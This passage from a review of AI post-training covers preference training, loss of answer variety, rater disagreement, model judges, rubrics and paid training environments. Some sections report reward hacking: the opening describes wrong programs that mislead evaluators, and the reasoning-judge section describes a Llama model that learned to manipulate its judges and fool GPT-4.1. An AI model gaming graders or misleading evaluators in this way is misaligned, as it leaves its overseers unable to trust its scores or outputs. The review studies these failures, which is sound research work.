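The programming evaluators were still sometimes misled, even though they could write and run their own tests. In one example, a wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set and was easier to catch. Wen and colleagues suggest aids such as model-written criticism and automatically generated tests, but note that researchers have rarely tried these on errors that are hard to spot. Rewarding actual correctness worked better, making the models more accurate and their wrong answers far less likely to mislead people, but it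 is possible only where someone can check correctness.

### Fewer kinds of answer

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike, even when each answer is good. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests, with 50 answers per model to each request. On a scale of similarity in meaning where 1 is identical, one model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82.

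These numbers need a better baseline, because Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of them also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition is still unexplained. Neither study collected human answers for comparison.

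Jiang and colleagues left the causes open. To find where variety disappears, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured it after each training stage of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives changes in variety as a percentage of the base model's:

| Version | Fine-tuning on example answers | Training on comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
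|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of variety came from fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on comparisons. Think lost most there, probably because its examples came from only two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model and regained some variety from a broader set of examples, so the comparison stage had more to remove.

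Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Quality can also rise while variety falls. The post-trained models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons by a model judge, although they were 63% less varied.

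Training a model on raters' comparisons can make its answers less varied, because the raters' tastes influence which answers are rewarded. One such taste is typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar text to novel text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a cause of lost variety that lies in the data rather than the algorithm. If the starting model already assigns high probability to familiar answers, rewarding them has the same effect as sharpening.

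Even if typicality bias were removed from the labels, optimisation could still make a model's answers less varied. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The reward gap is again 0.41, and optimal training multiplies the odds of the first answer by 1.5^(1/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, it gives that answer 98% of the time.

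The Olmo experiment doesn't measure these two causes separately. But the comparisons came largely from automated methods and model judges, so human raters' preference for the familiar can't directly explain Instruct's 23-point loss, though model judges could have a similar bias.

Users can still get some of the missing variety by asking for it. When researchers asked instruction-tuned models to choose at random among equally likely options, more than 94% of calls gave the same option, according to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). The same models could describe the correct probabilities. Verbalized sampling uses this ability by asking a model for several answers with their probabilities and then drawing one.

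Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that developers can't solve the problem at the answering stage alone, but the change they tested there was switching off the model's reasoning, so their result is weak evidence against better prompts. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training methods that keep rare but good answers in the preference data or reward novelty directly.

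### When raters want different things

Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a long one, and the model can't tell which group a user belongs to, the best single answer satisfies 60%. More labels can't raise that figure, because neither group is wrong. A single reward can record which answer users prefer on average, but it can't represent both groups' preferences.

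Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. Raters often disagreed, and reward models predicted their average preferences less well on the pairs that divided them most. Reward models also did worse when raters considered the two answers about equally good. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since there is little difference to predict.

Other disagreements come from people who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets was biased in particular directions, so averaging would not remove it. For 18.6% of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Outsiders often can't check for such problems because most major RLHF papers don't report how far their raters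 agreed, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

The choice of answers also limits what raters can express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset, found that answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model overwhelmingly favoured self-expression over traditional or survival-oriented values, so raters who wanted something else had little to choose from. The paper therefore proposed generating deliberately varied candidate answers.

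Developers could let users state which perspective they want, but one-sided training can weaken a model's ability to comply. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of six cultural divides, such as individualism and collectivism. As training continued, the models increasingly gave the trained side's answer even when the researchers explicitly asked for the other side's. The models mostly failed because they no longer recognised which answer matched the request; they rarely refused outright.

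Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of this ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged. The experiment was deliberately extreme, since developers normally train on many values at once. But it suggests a developer can choose a default for everyone without making the model useless to people who want something else.

### When better scores don't make a better model

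Even a reward model that predicts people's choices well may be a poor guide for training. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra, 2023) calls this problem objective mismatch. Accuracy on comparisons, the reward earned in training and results in the final evaluation are separate goals, and progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the next. Over-optimisation can cause a mismatch, but so can a reward model that is unreliable on the prompts used to train the language model.

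*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that training with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B improved results on three benchmarks but made models markedly worse on two tests of following instructions. Skywork was among the leaders on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models identify the better of two answers. Feedback from checklists scored lower on RewardBench but produced better models on most of the benchmarks.

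*Rufus-Air* reports the same problem in choosing prompts for RLHF. It considered three public preference datasets. In training on prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, even though HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between the reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, which would seem to make it the easiest of the three to learn from. *Rufus-Air* used prompts from HH-RLHF instead.

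## Feedback from models and experts in place of crowd comparisons

Crowd comparisons are expensive, and collecting more of them soon brings little improvement and cannot cancel out errors that raters share. Developers have therefore tried asking a model for the judgments instead, having experts write down what a good answer must contain, or buying tasks that come with their own tests. These methods all need fewer human judgments, but each depends on something else that can be scarce or faulty.

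### Labels written by a model

Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The company wrote a short list of principles, which it called a constitution, and trained a model in two stages:

1. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers in the light of a principle, and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it for reinforcement learning.

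People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, but nobody labelled answers as harmful or harmless. This also meant Anthropic could change the objective by editing the list instead of collecting new labels.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that human and model labels produced comparably good models for summarising and for helpful and harmless dialogue. Training helped even when the labels came from the model about to be trained. Crowd labels contain errors, though, so matching them is a modest standard.

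Newer studies find that people and model judges agree more on which of two models is better than on individual answers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a small study, used automated rewards to train a model, then had four model judges and a group of non-experts compare it with the starting model. A majority of the model judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the starting model in 13.3%. For people, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. Excluding ties, the trained model won 83% of the time with the model judges and 85% with people, so the main difference is that people called more ties.

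*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that GPT-5 Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts on individual research plans 75.3% of the time. A majority vote of three model judges did no better, agreeing with them 69.2% of the time, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

Developers can also discard doubtful labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) did this for grammar correction, keeping a label only if three model judges agreed. In a check of 100 pairs, unanimous labels matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% for split votes.

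### What helps a judge

A judge model with no more knowledge than the model being trained can add new information only if it gets that information from outside. Written principles describe what people want, a reference answer supplies facts the judge may lack, and a tool such as a search engine lets it check claims. Extra thinking time adds no outside information, but it can help the judge find errors using the knowledge it already has.

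Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured the effect of thinking time. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the true judge and trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges to imitate it. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Average thinking tokens per verdict | Agreement with the large judge |
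|---|---|
| 43 | 79.9 |
| 200 | 86.0 |
| 982 | 89.3 |

The first increase, nearly fivefold, added about 6 points, and the next added about 3. Giving a judge criteria written for each request also helped. With these criteria, the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason rose from 41.7 to 60.9, but that of a trained one rose only from 87.8 to 89.7.

Liu and colleagues then trained language models against these judges. Training against judges that did not reason led to ordinary over-optimisation, and the large judge's scores eventually fell. This happened even with the judge that had criteria, whose agreement of 89.7 was slightly higher than the best reasoning judge's. Agreement on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor predictor of how reliable a judge will remain when models are trained against it.

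When models were trained against the best reasoning judges, the large judge's scores kept rising too. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to manipulate the judges instead of doing what users asked. Its answers also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark, where the Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it. More thinking had made the judge harder to exploit in the usual way, but the model found another way that scored well on every automatic measure.

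### Self-preference

Besides their bias towards length, model judges can favour an answer for its position or sentiment, according to earlier work reviewed in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own answers, is a particular problem in training because developers often use a model to grade its own answers or those of a closely related model.

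A model acting as judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. To rule this out, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two other models had scored about equally. Of 20 judges, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine other models'. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, compared with 43% for similar answers by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, compared with 42%. Stronger models were not reliably fairer. Having judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

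Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that can be checked automatically, so they knew the right verdict. Among programs that failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass one it had written as one written by an unrelated model. Such mistakes were rare, since GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. Some may not be favouritism, because a model that misreads a problem while writing a program may well misread it again while checking the program.

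Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as lenient with its own programs, although Yang and colleagues had found it biased against its own answers in conversation. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and assume it holds for another. A panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference on an instruction-following test but did not remove it, and more reasoning effort did not reduce it. If the next judge trains on these verdicts, the bias may grow, much as the judge trained on its own verdicts drifted until it rejected nearly everything.

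### More votes and more anchors

Verdicts from a model cost little, so a developer can collect more of them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, tested this with generative reward models, which write out their reasoning and then name the better of two answers. In one version, the reward model compares a language model's answers with one another, and each answer's reward depends on how many others it beats. In the other, it compares them with "anchors", answers to the same prompt from a fixed earlier model.

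With a 3-billion-parameter reward model and an older way of turning verdicts into scores, the trained model scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. Ranking answers against one another instead raised its score to 36.4%, and taking the majority of eight verdicts on each comparison raised it further to 37.8%. Using eight times as many verdicts therefore added only 1.4 points, compared with 5 points from the better scoring method.

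The returns kept diminishing as Wang and colleagues added votes or anchors. Eight or 16 anchors were enough for a substantial gain, while with 256 the results levelled off or got slightly worse. Sampling error explains part of this. If an answer would beat a share p of all possible anchors, comparing it with n independent ones estimates p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5, the error is 0.18 with eight anchors, 0.13 with 16 and 0.03 with 256. Going from 16 to 256 anchors requires 16 times as many comparisons and makes the estimate four times as precise, but the added precision matters little if the ranking was already mostly right. Wang and colleagues suspect that large sets of anchors also become repetitive. Adding votes or anchors cannot correct a preference that the judge has in every comparison.

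### Turning expertise into criteria

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer to a particular question should do. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to extend RLVR to questions that no program can mark. One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. Somewhat shortened, the rubric reads as follows, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave each category:

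| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains what the base deficit of 40 means | Optional | 0.3 |
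| Avoids recommending the full amount without mentioning the risk | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A model judge marks each criterion c as met (1) or not (0), and the reward is

r = Σ w·c / Σ w

where w is the weight. Suppose one answer works out 780 mEq in detail and recommends giving all of it. If the judge gives full credit for the working, it earns 2.7 of the 5.3 available points, or 51%. Another answer recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of giving more, but shows no working. It earns 2.6 points, or 49%. The rubric contains the right medical knowledge, yet adding up the points puts the dangerous answer slightly ahead.

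Gunjal and colleagues also found that fixed weights can be brittle. Their best method shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one overall score from 1 to 10. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 medical prompts, using different sources of reward, and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors:

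| What the judge used to give a reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, made from reference answers | 35.9% |

Breaking a question into criteria helped about as much as seeing a reference answer, and doing both helped most. Human-written rubrics had no clear advantage over rubrics that models wrote from reference answers. For these questions, experts may therefore contribute mainly by writing good answers, which a model can turn into criteria.

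The scores may be biased, because Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells training data, and used the same small model, GPT-4o mini, both to give rewards and to grade their main tests. But rubric training also improved results by up to 7% in relative terms over a judge without a rubric on multiple-choice science questions, where the judge's preferences have little influence. Rubrics can also complement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

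An expert writes a rubric once for each question, and the judge can then use it to grade any number of answers. The limit becomes the number of questions that someone understands well enough to write criteria for, rather than the number of verdicts. A generic list can't replace question-specific criteria, because results were worse when Gunjal and colleagues applied the same criteria to every question.

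### Tasks that come with a test

Specialists can instead build the task and its test, so that nobody has to judge each attempt. Many of these tasks run in an environment, a simulated workplace where the model can take actions. The environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the model has to summarise revenue by region and a grader compares the result with a reference solution.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, simulated customer support at a computer parts shop, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records. Experts wrote the tasks and grading rubrics. A criterion might require the model to detect that a power supply is too weak for a customer's graphics card. After training on 1,000 tasks, GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, met every criterion on 36.8% of the held-out tasks, up from 25.4%. It also gained 4.5 to 7.4 points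 on three outside tests of tool use.

*Rufus-Air* reports similar transfer. Training on about 2,000 tool-use tasks raised scores on two outside tests by 7.8 and 9.8 points, and results in mathematics, science and programming stayed about the same or rose modestly.

This is better evidence of a gain in capability than a judge's approval, because the outside tests had no part in the training. But neither experiment compares expert-written tasks with the same number of model-written ones, so they don't show how much the experts added. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells environments, and they attribute the transfer partly to realism. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) casts some doubt on that explanation. It found that training agents in one domain often made them worse in others, and that training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, preserved other skills better than training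 on a simulated online shop.

Developers are still spending heavily on such tasks. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. Several of them put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Barber and Denain also cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, not counting the cost of the environments.

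Mercor, which hires professionals such as doctors and lawyers to help train models, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds training environments, as Riley reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). These figures are evidence of demand, but they don't measure how much the tasks improve models. Developers could be buying them merely because they are afraid of falling behind.

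Good tasks are also hard to produce in bulk. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, and that graders need many revisions before models stop exploiting them. Tasks also become less useful as the model masters them, and one interviewee suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A developer therefore has to keep buying harder tasks, which fewer people can write, as the model improves.

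### What still needs people

A model can draft criteria and apply them, but someone has to decide what they should reward. Whether a medical assistant should answer briefly or mention every risk depends on what it is for, and more medical data won't settle that. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. They also found that disagreement between judges helps identify the criteria most prone to bias, so a developer with little expert time could have experts review those first.

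People also have to check the judge. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* did this with 100 samples, each reviewed by three experts, and found that model judges were stricter than the experts about whether a plan met a criterion. Strictness does little harm if it lowers the scores of all answers to a question equally, because GRPO only uses the differences between those scores, but a bias towards one kind of answer changes what the model learns.

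Checking 100 samples is enough to expose a badly broken judge, but at around 75% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the check can miss a small bias. The samples also need to come from the model being trained, both at the start and late in the run. The manipulation that Liu and colleagues found became effective only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, and people had to read the answers to recognise it.
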